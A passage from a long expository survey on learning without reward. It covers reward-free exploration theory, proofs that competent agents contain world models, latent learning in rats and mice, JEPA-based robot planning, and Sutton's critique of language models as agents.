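This section has not yet covered how much experience the agent needs. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chi Jin and colleagues asked how much more an agent needs if it learns the reward only after exploring. Their agent explores for a number of H-step episodes, then receives an arbitrary reward function and must produce a policy whose return is within ε of the best.

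The exploration works as follows:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent sets itself a temporary reward of 1 for being there and learns a policy that gets it there as often as possible.
2. It gathers data by following a random mixture of these policies and trying random actions where they lead.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the data.
4. When the real reward arrives, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

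A representation can leave out states that no policy reaches often, because they can't contribute much to any return. While the agent explores, the temporary rewards give it the purpose of being able to get everywhere.

With S states and A actions, this takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring powers of H and logarithms. Learning for one known reward takes on the order of SA/ε² episodes, so not knowing the reward increases the number of episodes by a factor of S. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this factor.

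An agent that must be ready for every reward needs more data than one with a known reward. When the reward is known, the agent has to estimate only one average for each action, the value of whatever comes next. With n tries, the error in that average shrinks like 1/√n, however many states there are. An agent that must be ready for every reward has to get this average right for every possible assignment of values to states, so it has to learn the whole distribution of next states. With S states, the error in that distribution shrinks like √(S/n). In a world of 1,000 states, the agent needs about 1,000 times as many tries for the same accuracy.

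Most of this extra experience is needed because the agent must be ready for every conceivable reward. Xuezhou Zhang, Yuzhe Ma and Adish Singla showed in *Task-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that if the agent will face N rewards, chosen without regard to its data, the experience it needs grows only by a factor of about log N. Going from a thousand possible rewards to a million doubles that factor. A rough idea of what people will ask for can therefore greatly reduce the experience a robot needs, even if the list of requests is long.

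These bounds depend on the number of individual states, so they don't apply directly to images. An agent that sees images needs an encoder to identify which images show the same state.

### What competence at many goals implies

Levine argued that a policy trained to reach every possible goal has in effect learned how the world responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Researchers generally use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among its meanings, and mentions that even a policy can count as containing a world model.

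The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the lever, pull it, and see the lamp come on next", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

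The proof treats the agent as a black box and offers it choices. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with an unknown probability p. The agent has to pull it ten times, and it wins in one of two ways:

- It starts by stepping left, and the lamp then lights at most k times.
- It starts by stepping right, and the lamp then lights more than k times.

The first step reveals which result the agent's policy favours. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two lights is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore steps right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The switch shows that the typical number of lights is 3 out of 10, so p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every action and every next state recovers the whole model from the policy, with an error of at most

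√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a p of 0.3, a δ of 0.1 and goals with 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.07, and this bound halves with about four times as many subgoals. For a rare event with a p of 0.001, the bound is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may contain almost no information about a rare crash. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals cover only the next step doesn't need to contain a model.

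In a random world of 20 states and five actions, they recovered models from agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error in these models still fell roughly in line with the formula as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to policies that choose at random and to agents that don't observe the whole state. It also shows that simpler choices can be used to estimate p, the probability that the lamp lights. For example, an agent might choose between the lamp lighting once and the lamp failing to light several times in a row. If p is 0.3, the agent prefers three failures (a probability of 0.34) to one light, but prefers one light to four failures (0.24). These two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32.

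The theorem's main weakness is its choice of goals. Cifuentes notes that after its first step, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because it will eventually reach the lever and nothing penalises delay. Only the first choice, a bet on p, requires skill. The theorem therefore comes close to stating that an agent which bets well on every probability must contain information about every probability. This is different from testing whether a robot can fetch tea and fold laundry. Cifuentes suggests that penalising delay might make his partially observed version of the theorem false.

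The result also depends on how the goals are stated. An agent that can't see anything could satisfy his premises only if its policy already reflected the hidden probabilities. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, the result need not hold for the hidden state. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model of the observations, for agents that can restart from the same situation. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent falls short of the required competence, its behaviour can look nearly optimal under a model that is wrong about at least one transition.

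Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also establishes only that competence at all these goals requires predictive information, not that prediction is enough. An encoder that has learned to predict may still have discarded information that one of the goals requires.

### Whether most goals share the same features

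Prediction could still be good preparation for action if most goals depended on the same few features and a predictor tended to keep them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives one reason to expect this in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, which describes an agent as something that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes. Most information fades on the way to distant places and times, so goals about them can depend only on the information that lasts.

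If a feature with two values keeps its value at each step with probability 0.9, its present value gives less than 0.01 bits of information about its value ten steps later. A feature that keeps its value with probability 0.999 gives 0.92 bits. An encoder trained to predict the distant future would retain the second feature and drop the first, and an agent whose goal is ten steps away seems to lose little without the first.

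Ollivier found that three families of reward led to the same features, which were long-range for a patient agent, but this agreement is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. In his approximation, a family of rewards affects the average return only through the average product of the rewards at any two state-action pairs. All three families spread their rewards evenly over the data, so these averages are the same for each, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. Human requests concentrate on cups, doors and other people, and a family of rewards with that emphasis could favour other features.

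The signal at the two doors is a more direct counterexample, because it lasts at most one trial but still helps the agent find food. A cue for a choice can vanish at once, as long as the effect of the choice lasts. Traffic lights, cards and spoken warnings are all cues of this sort.

The claim is therefore more plausible for outcomes than for cues. Almost any household task depends on where the robot is, what it is holding and how much charge it has left, and these persist long enough that encoding them improves prediction. Cues differ from task to task. A kettle's whistle matters for making tea, and a baby's cry for looking after a child. The robot can learn to respond to such cues only if its encoder still registers brief sounds that nothing in the room made predictable.

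## What animals learn without reward

Animals often explore a place long before they need anything from it. In the early twentieth century, many psychologists doubted that animals could learn much this way. They accepted some version of Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal learns a response because something rewarding follows it. On that view, a rat that never finds food in a maze would learn little about the route through it.

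### A maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this view in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). They put hungry rats in a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end on every run, a second group never did, and a third found it only from day 11.

The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. The other two groups also improved somewhat without food, as Ormrod (2008) describes in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*. Once the third group began finding food, its errors fell sharply, and it matched and then surpassed the rats that had found food from the start. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the original data, shows that each rat ran once a day and that the third group had caught up by day 12.

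By then the first group had completed 11 runs with food and the third group only one. If rats learned the route only from runs with food, the third group should have performed on day 12 as the first group had on day 2. The rats in the third group must have learned much of the route during the ten days without food. Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that reward affects what an animal does more than what it learns. His conclusion is close to Patel's view that a learner can use a goal to select from knowledge it already has.

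The experiment doesn't show what form this knowledge took. Psychologists have often read Tolman's 1948 paper on "cognitive maps" as an early theory of inner representations, but *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that this reading distorts it. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Jonson, 1957) tested an explanation that needs no map. In this explanation, rats tire of dead ends and start to avoid them, so they get the most practice on the correct path, and the unfed rats would have acquired a habit.

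In *An Experimental Analysis of Latent Learning* (1949), John Seward let rats spend half an hour exploring a maze with one white arm and one black arm. When he later put food in one of the arms, they learned to go there much faster than rats that had not explored. Habit explains this result less well, because neither arm was a dead end that the rats could have learned to avoid.

Latent learning also doesn't require the cortex. Celeste Wirsig and Harvey Grill (1982) found that rats without a cortex did as well as intact rats on a latent-learning task involving the taste of salt. Researchers therefore have to record from the cortex to find out what it learns without reward.

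### Mice in virtual corridors

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) studied learning without reward in mice. Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, surrounded by screens that showed a virtual corridor four metres long. Photographs of natural textures covered the corridor's walls. In a typical pair of corridors, one showed leaves and the other circles, and the two appeared in random order.

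One group of mice was thirsty and could get water in one of the two corridors, after a sound played at a random point. Within about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation mostly in the rewarded corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for about as long and heard the same sound, but was not thirsty and received no water there. A third group saw only striped gratings. The corridor moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough and otherwise stood still, so the walls went by at the same speed for all the mice.

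Before and after training, the researchers recorded from between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at a time. The recordings covered the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive most visual input, and the higher visual areas around it. For each neuron they calculated

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (½σ₁ + ½σ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron with an average activity of 3 among leaves and 2 among circles, and a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a d′ of 0.5. Zhong and colleagues counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction.

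After training, the medial higher areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain, contained many more selective neurons in the rewarded mice (p = 0.007) and the unrewarded mice (p = 0.0003), but not in the mice that had seen gratings (p = 0.32). (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect.) Exposure to the textures was therefore enough to produce the change without reward, but exposure to virtual corridors in general was not.

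These tests compare each group with itself before training, so they show that both groups gained selective neurons, but not that the gains were equal. With only four rewarded and nine unrewarded mice in this comparison, the tests could easily have missed a moderate extra effect of reward.

The researchers later tested a finer distinction by introducing a new section of the same leaf photograph, which they never paired with water. The rewarded mice licked in response to it at first, then stopped after about a week of further training. By then, their medial areas of cortex had gained neurons that distinguished the two leaf patterns. The unrewarded mice had gained such neurons too, although neither pattern had ever signalled water for them and no task had required them to tell the two apart.

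The groups differed in the anterior higher areas, nearer the front of the brain. In rewarded mice, some neurons there became active in the corridor with water and stopped firing when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, just when licking increased, so it did not simply reflect licking. It seems to track the expectation of reward. Zhong and colleagues found no comparable increase in such neurons in the unrewarded mice.

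The results show that the visual cortex can learn without an experimenter's reward, but not which learning rule it uses. Prediction is one candidate, because a mouse running at 60 centimetres per second spends almost seven seconds in each corridor, so what it sees now is a good guide to what it will see next. But other forms of unsupervised learning could also separate the textures, and Zhong and colleagues leave the comparison with specific theories to future work.

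The selection problem was also easy in the corridors, as it was for slow feature analysis in the simulated fish tank. The textures filled most of the mouse's view and were the main difference between corridors, so a code that kept the most prominent features would have kept what the task needed. A harder test would put the cue for water in a small patch, like Pendharkar's, and cover the walls with a pattern unrelated to water.

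### Learning the task afterwards

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether exposure without reward helps mice learn a task. Of 23 new mice, eleven ran through textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no such pretraining. All 23 then trained for five days on a pair of textures, which the mice pretrained on textures had already seen. On the first day of training, the mice received water without having to do anything, and from the second day they had to lick for it.

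The mice pretrained on textures learned fastest. On the first day that required licking, one of them stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. By the fifth day all three groups distinguished the corridors well, so pretraining sped up learning but did not improve final performance. The table gives the p-values for the differences between groups.

| Training day | Textures and no pretraining | Textures and gratings | Gratings and no pretraining |
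|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The comparison between textures and gratings matters most, because both groups had the same practice at running through virtual corridors. The two groups differed clearly only on the second day, and Zhong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Multiplying that day's p-value by five, a simple correction for testing on five days, gives 0.17. On the first day, both pretrained groups differed from the mice without pretraining but not from each other, which suggests that some of the benefit came from familiarity with the set-up.

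The evidence that pretraining helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps by improving how the brain represents the textures. The researchers also recorded neural activity and tested learning speed in different mice, and they did not switch off the medial areas to see whether the advantage disappeared.

### Reward in the primary visual cortex

Reward does change sensory codes in some conditions. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) imaged V1 neurons while mice viewed gratings at four angles. The mice then saw only one of these gratings for 15 minutes a day over five days, under various conditions with nine mice each. Afterward, the researchers tested the responses to all four angles again.

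| Condition during the five days | Neurons selective for the repeated grating |
|---|---|
| Grating on a screen, no reward | fewer |
| Grating in a virtual corridor, no reward | no significant change |
| Grating in a virtual corridor, water for licking in the right zone | more |

In the rewarded task, the neurons' average preferred angle also shifted about 14 degrees towards the repeated grating, and a decoder identified that grating from their activity about 10% more accurately than before. Responses to the grating at right angles to it, which the mice had not seen during the five days, did not change significantly in any of these conditions.

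Water also strengthened the code when it came at random times and the mice had no task to learn. Reward here acted like the weight w at the two doors, since it increased the share of neurons devoted to a stimulus without making that stimulus easier to predict.

Zhong and colleagues found their gains in the medial areas, whereas Henschke and colleagues recorded only in V1, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Zhong's study, the overall share of selective neurons in V1 changed little in either group. Selectivity fell slightly in one part of V1 in the unrewarded mice, much as it did in Henschke's mice that watched a screen without reward. The stimuli also differed. V1 neurons respond to the angle of a grating without any training, so there may be little left to learn about gratings except how many neurons to devote to them. Telling one leaf pattern from another requires combinations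 of features that a mouse has probably never needed before.

Perhaps exposure alone builds codes for new patterns in higher areas, while reward changes how much of V1 represents a familiar feature. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would require recordings from both regions in the same mice, with and without reward, for both kinds of stimulus.

### States that exist only within a task

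Some distinctions matter only because reward depends on them. Suppose a rat gets food for alternating between a left and a right lever. The levers look the same whichever one it pressed last, but the correct choice depends on that press. A rat whose representation doesn't distinguish having just pressed left from having just pressed right can do no better than choose at random, which earns food half the time, while a rat that keeps track of the difference can earn food every time.

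Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* (2014) that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represents such states. They argued that the region matters most when the animal can't see what state it is in. Animals with damage to this region can still learn which of two visible cues brings food, but they often do badly when they have to alternate between two choices. They also adapt slowly when the rewarded and unrewarded cues are swapped. On the paper's account, this is because they have to unlearn the old values first, while an intact animal can treat the swap as a second state and learn separate values for it.

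Nicolas Schuck and colleagues, including Wilson and Niv, found support for this in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space* (2016). People performed a task in which the correct response depended partly on the previous trial. The researchers used scans of the orbitofrontal cortex to decode parts of the task state that were not visible on the screen. Other neuroscientists hold that the region mainly represents how much the available options are worth, and recordings show such signals too.

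The proposal gives the goal a larger role in shaping the code than the results from visual cortex do. If only the left lever gave food, the rat could safely merge the two situations. But reward need not build the code directly. A predictor with a memory could also learn to keep track of the last press if food was among the things it had to predict. The predictive map that Stachenfeld and colleagues attribute to the hippocampus depends on reward only through the animal's behaviour.

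### Artificial networks and the mouse cortex

To study which training objectives produce codes that resemble those of the cortex, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, trained networks in many ways and compared them with recordings from six visual areas of mice viewing 118 natural images. They fitted a linear map from each network's activity to each neuron's responses to half of the images, then measured how well it predicted the responses to the other half.

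The closest match came from a fairly shallow network trained on low-resolution images with a contrastive objective. This objective trains the network to give similar codes to two altered versions of a picture, cropped or recoloured for example, and different codes to other pictures. The best models predicted mouse responses 90% as well as one mouse's responses predict another's. A deeper network used in earlier studies of mice, trained on labelled images, reached 56%.

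| Network | Training | Match to neurons, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an eight-layer image network | Contrastive | 41.3% |
| AlexNet | Image labels | 37.3% |
| Separate network for video | Predicting later codes | 36.3% |
| Four-layer network | Reconstruction | 36.0% |
| Four-layer network | None | 32.8% |

The differences are modest, since even an untrained network scored almost 33%. The comparison also gives little support to prediction in particular. The highest-scoring objective doesn't involve predicting what comes next, and the one network trained to do so scored lower, although its design and training data also differed. The contrastive objective also depends on human judgment. A designer chooses how to alter the pictures, and so decides which differences the code should ignore, which supplies some of what a distortion function would.

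Nayebi and colleagues then tested the codes in a simulated rodent with a realistic body. They froze its visual encoder and trained only the rest of the system to collect rewards in a maze. The rodent earned an average reward of 297 with a contrastive encoder trained on ordinary photographs, 262 with an encoder trained on the labels of the same photographs, and 412 with a contrastive encoder trained on images from the maze itself.

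But an encoder trained on the maze's rewards, together with the rest of the agent, scored higher still, at 462. The contrastive encoder, trained without reward, reached 89% of that score. It was also more useful than the reward-trained encoder for judging the category, position, size and pose of objects and for recognising textures, and it matched the mouse neurons more closely. A mouse has to use one visual system for many purposes, which may be why its cortex resembles the more general encoder.

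### The drives of an unrewarded animal

The visual areas of Zhong's mice changed before the mice had anything to gain by telling the textures apart, so the mice learned without reward from the experimenters or a goal fixed in advance. But they still had appetites, fears and curiosity, and brains that evolution had shaped to serve them, so they did not learn without any goal.

The unrewarded mice in Zhong and colleagues' experiment may have found running itself rewarding. Mice run on wheels of their own accord, and during training and imaging, Zhong and colleagues replaced the wheels in the cages with tubes to try to make the mice keener to run on the ball. The virtual corridor moved only while a mouse ran, so the unrewarded mice saw the textures go by while doing something they may have enjoyed. If enjoyment has the same effect as the random drops of water in Henschke's experiment, it could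 have strengthened the code for whatever was on the walls. The control group that saw gratings doesn't rule this out, because running would have strengthened their code for gratings instead. However, Henschke's mice could also run through an unrewarded corridor, and V1's code for the grating there did not improve, which is evidence against this explanation.

Thirst may also have played a part in the separate test of learning speed. The researchers restricted the mice's water for the five days before reward training began, which overlapped with the end of pretraining. On the last two days of pretraining, the mice also learned to drink from the spout after their runs. No textures were on display while they drank, but the mice may still have wanted water during the runs.

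Animals also explore without being hungry. Fitzgerald, Isler and colleagues (1985), in *Maze patrolling by rats with and without food reward*, studied rats that could eat freely outside the experiment. Food in a maze slowed the rats where they found it, but it didn't change their patterns of movement or make their exploration more efficient. An inborn tendency to patrol gives an animal varied experience of a place, much as the temporary rewards in Jin's method do for an artificial agent. Tolman's unrewarded rats may have learned the maze partly for this reason.

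Attention to new things could affect the code more directly. When Zhong and colleagues first showed mice the second leaf pattern, many neurons in V1 and the lateral areas responded selectively to it. After another week of exposure, far fewer did, whether or not the mice had been receiving water elsewhere. A brain that responds strongly to novelty may learn more from new patterns than from familiar ones, so some inputs would have priority before any reward arrives.

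Inborn wiring adds a further bias. Zhong and colleagues imaged two mice that had grown up in complete darkness and saw no difference between them and the others. Two animals are too few to establish much, but the observation fits the idea that much of the visual system's structure develops without visual experience. Evolution may have selected that structure because it helps mice find food and avoid predators. According to Byrnes, inborn circuits also signal to the cortex which inputs are worth modelling. The results in the medial areas fit more easily with Doya's view that the cortex does unsupervised learning, but they don't rule out such signals.

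No experiment can remove every drive from a living mouse, but researchers could test some of them separately. They could move the corridor past a stationary mouse to see whether the medial areas still learn the textures when running doesn't affect the scene. They could also block dopamine or acetylcholine in the visual cortex during unrewarded exposure. If the selective neurons still appeared, the case for learning from the statistics of the input alone would be much stronger. If they did not, then even learning without reward would require a signal that also carries information about reward, novelty or attention.

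## Large pretrained predictors put to work

Unlike a mouse, whose drives no experimenter can remove, a neural network starts with no drives, so engineers can train it on prediction alone and give it a goal afterwards. They have tried this on a large scale with video and text.

### Predicting codes instead of pixels

The best-known case for training predictors on video is Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that a machine should learn most of what it knows about the world by watching, and then use that knowledge to plan. He opposes predicting pixels. In a video of a field, nobody can predict how each blade of grass will move, so a network that has to generate the next frame uses capacity on details it will get wrong anyway.

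His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a form of latent self-prediction. The network is given part of a video and predicts the code of the rest. Because the encoder also produces the target, it can leave out the blades of grass, but it can also leave out unpredictable things that matter, as happened with the patch in Pendharkar's toy images.

LeCun saw that such a code might miss what a task needs, so he suggested training extra outputs to predict variables that designers know to be relevant to a class of tasks. His proposed machine also has a partly hard-wired cost module that scores how bad a situation is for the machine. Most of the learning in his design is prediction, but the design still includes goals.

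Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network of this type on more than a million hours of internet video, which is over a century of footage. One training step runs as follows:

1. The system cuts a clip into blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them.
2. The encoder, which has up to a billion weights, turns the visible blocks into codes.
3. A predictor uses these codes to guess the code of each hidden block.
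4. A second encoder produces the actual codes of the hidden blocks, and training reduces the difference between these and the guesses.

The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first one's, and a stop-gradient keeps them fixed during each training step. This helps prevent collapse. The hidden blocks can lie anywhere in the clip, so the network learns to fill gaps in space and time, not only to predict the future.

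### A robot arm steered by a picture

A network trained this way can complete a video, but it has no information about the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each frame came with seven numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening, and the change in these numbers between frames served as the action. They used no rewards, task labels or record of which attempts had succeeded.

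To make the arm do something, a person gives the system a picture of the desired result. A planner then looks for the action a that minimises

E(a) = |P(a, s, z) − z_goal|

Here z is the code of the current camera image, s is the state of the gripper, P is the code that the model predicts will follow the action, and z_goal is the code of the picture. The planner tries 800 random actions, keeps those with the lowest E, and samples new ones around them. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again. Choosing one action takes 16 seconds.

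Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, running ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
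| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, an observed success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%, but most of the differences from Octo are too large to be due to chance.

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had further trained on the same robot data. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action and never placed an object successfully, while planning with V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with cups and 50% with boxes. This supports LeCun's preference as an engineering choice. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting codes, because the two models also differed in size and training data, and the planner could try only a tenth as many actions with Cosmos.

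### Where the goal comes in

The picture is the most visible source of the goal. For picking up and placing, a person supplied three pictures of the object: in the gripper, near its destination and finally in place. The system worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. So a person had already split the task into subgoals, a problem the Thousand Brains Project has yet to solve for its dinner table. Assran and colleagues say that without these intermediate pictures, the system would have to plan further ahead, where the model's errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

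The distance in E also determines how much each difference between two codes matters. It is a distortion function in Shannon's sense, and it weights all differences equally. Suppose that moving the gripper to exactly the pictured position lowers E by 5, and having the cup in the gripper lowers it by 1. An action that gets the position right but knocks the cup over then lowers E by 5. An action that grips the cup but stops a little short might lower E by only 4, with 3 from the position and 1 from the cup, so the planner would choose the action that knocks the cup over.

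People's purposes also affect the training data. Operators controlled the arm in the 62 hours of robot video, so the clips show attempts to do things with objects. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source, 1.6 million hours from YouTube, to favour scenes resembling four collections of videos, most of which show human activities. Filtering raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1.4 points. They also chose by hand how often to sample each source. A 134,000-hour collection of tutorials supplied 32% of the samples, and the YouTube collection supplied 19%.

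The resulting representation contains information about what people do. Assran and colleagues trained a classifier on it to predict the next action in kitchen videos one second ahead. Averaged across types of action, the right answer was among the classifier's five best guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. The encoder learned without reward or a goal fixed in advance, but the people who filmed its training videos had already pointed the camera at what mattered to them.

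### What makes such planning work

In *V-JEPA 2.1*, a later version, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that the visible blocks also contribute to the loss, which encourages the code to keep track of where things are. They report that a real robot then grasped objects successfully 20 percentage points more often. In *JEPA-VLA* (2026), adding V-JEPA 2's code to a policy that learns from demonstrations raised its success rate by 7.4% on a standard set of simulated tasks.

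Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared the design choices in these planners. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), they found that success depends on giving the predictor the action as input and on predicting codes instead of pixels. Rakelly and colleagues' theory also supports including the action.

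The distance to the goal has turned out to be a weak point. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested three common ways of preventing collapse and found that none gave the distances between codes a useful meaning. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52% of trials in a task with a cup and in 41 to 76% in a task with a cliff. The encoders had placed the codes for tipped cups among those for upright ones, so a planner that relies on distance can rate a tipped cup as close to the goal even though the agent may be unable to set it upright again.

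Several groups have tried to fix this. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reshapes the code so that its distances better reflect closeness to the goal, and planning improved on both manipulation and navigation. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the code so that the distance between two situations approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. Because cost is a matter of value, this gives the code a general goal structure, though not a particular task. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang point out that planners often score a predicted situation many steps ahead but replan long before reaching it. In two tasks, scoring the last step the agent would actually carry out fixed the problem.

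In other cases the code lacks the information altogether. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes codes that have not collapsed but still omit physical facts needed for planning, and shows that training directly on those facts improves planning.

Better prediction does not reliably fix these faults. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) took a small JEPA model that could already push a block to a target and trained it for five more rounds, in three runs. In the first round, the error in predicting the next step fell by 32% and planning success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four rounds, the error fell by another 11%, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved after the first round or later, the correlation between prediction error and planning success was −0.01.

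The task left room for improvement, since the original model succeeded only 80% of the time when the block started in places that were rare in the training data. Success from those places rose to 89% after the first round and then stopped rising, even though prediction kept improving. In a second task, where the agent moves between two rooms, further training cut the prediction error by 93% but barely changed planning performance. Cheung and He caution that each evaluation used only 50 test cases, so they could have missed changes of a few points. But the result fits Grimm and colleagues' argument that accuracy helps a planner only where its decisions depend on it.

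*Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops forward prediction entirely. It draws a straight line from the code of the present image to the code of the goal and trains a network to infer the action for each segment of the line. The encoder learns only from how well these actions match recorded ones. The method succeeded in 98% of trials on average over four simulated tasks, compared with a published 86% for the kind of model that Cheung and He studied. A simpler method, which infers the action directly from the two codes, reached 96%. Training on recorded actions can therefore replace forward prediction on these tasks, at least when the recordings show behaviour worth repeating.

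### Text written for a purpose

A language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The light turned red, so she pressed the" and the next token is "brake". If the model gave "brake" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.15 bits, and if it gave 0.05, the loss is 4.32 bits. To predict many such sentences well, the model has to represent the colour of the light and something of what drivers are trying to do.

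The writer of this sentence has already decided what matters, in effect applying a distortion function before the model receives any input. The light is a speck in the self-driving car's video, but "The light turned red" makes up four of the sentence's nine words, and the sentence doesn't mention the clouds. Text also records what people did and why, so it carries information about their goals, as Pendharkar's recordings of a mostly successful agent did.

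A network trained to predict people's actions can perform better than any of the people it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in chess games between players rated up to 1000. When it nearly always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it performed at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often a good one.

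Pretraining on text uses no reward for outcomes and fixes no goal in advance, but a language model still learns about many people's goals from the data, without adopting any one of them. It learns to continue a safety manual and a saboteur's note equally well, and it predicts each text partly from what its author wants.

### Sutton's argument

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that this isn't enough to produce an agent. His case has four premises:

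1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. He takes this definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.
2. A goal is about the world, which the agent can change, so next-token prediction is not a goal.
3. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that leads to the most reward, but next-token prediction has no equivalent.
4. Prior knowledge is an early estimate of something that experience can later check. If no action is right, experience has nothing to check, so what the model has learned from text can't count as prior knowledge about how to act.

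Sutton concludes that language models are a poor starting point for agents that learn from experience. He adds that they model what a person would say rather than what would happen.

The first premise is a definition, and most of the replies concern the other three. Patel objected to the second premise, arguing that the text does supply a right answer, the next token. Sutton's distinction still holds, because the model's guesses in training have no effect on the text that follows. When the model generates text, its tokens become part of its own input, and if it controls a web browser, they can place an order. But the pretraining loss did not measure such effects, so something else has to determine whether the order was a good idea.

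The third premise is true of pretraining alone, just as the toy crossing has no best policy without rewards. Developers address this by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining. Sutton acknowledged in the interview that mathematics is a special case, since finding a proof can serve as a goal.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Patel replied in a later essay that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on a continuum, and that imitation gives a model a prior from which to learn by experience. GRPO, a common method for training language models on reward, shows how this learning depends on the prior. The model writes a group of answers to one question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

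*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied this method to a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least one correct answer in a group of eight. A model that solved it one time in a million would average one correct answer per 125,000 groups. Pretraining did not define which answers were correct, but it made correct answers common enough to be rewarded during training. In this sense, a model can acquire prior knowledge before the goal exists.

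Sutton's additional claim is too strong, because people also write about what happens. In a test described below, a small language model with no special training in prediction correctly predicted the results of actions in a simulated household 46% of the time. His complaint that language models don't keep learning from the outcomes of their actions after training is harder to answer by pointing to what they learned during training.

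### Whether reward adds abilities or selects them

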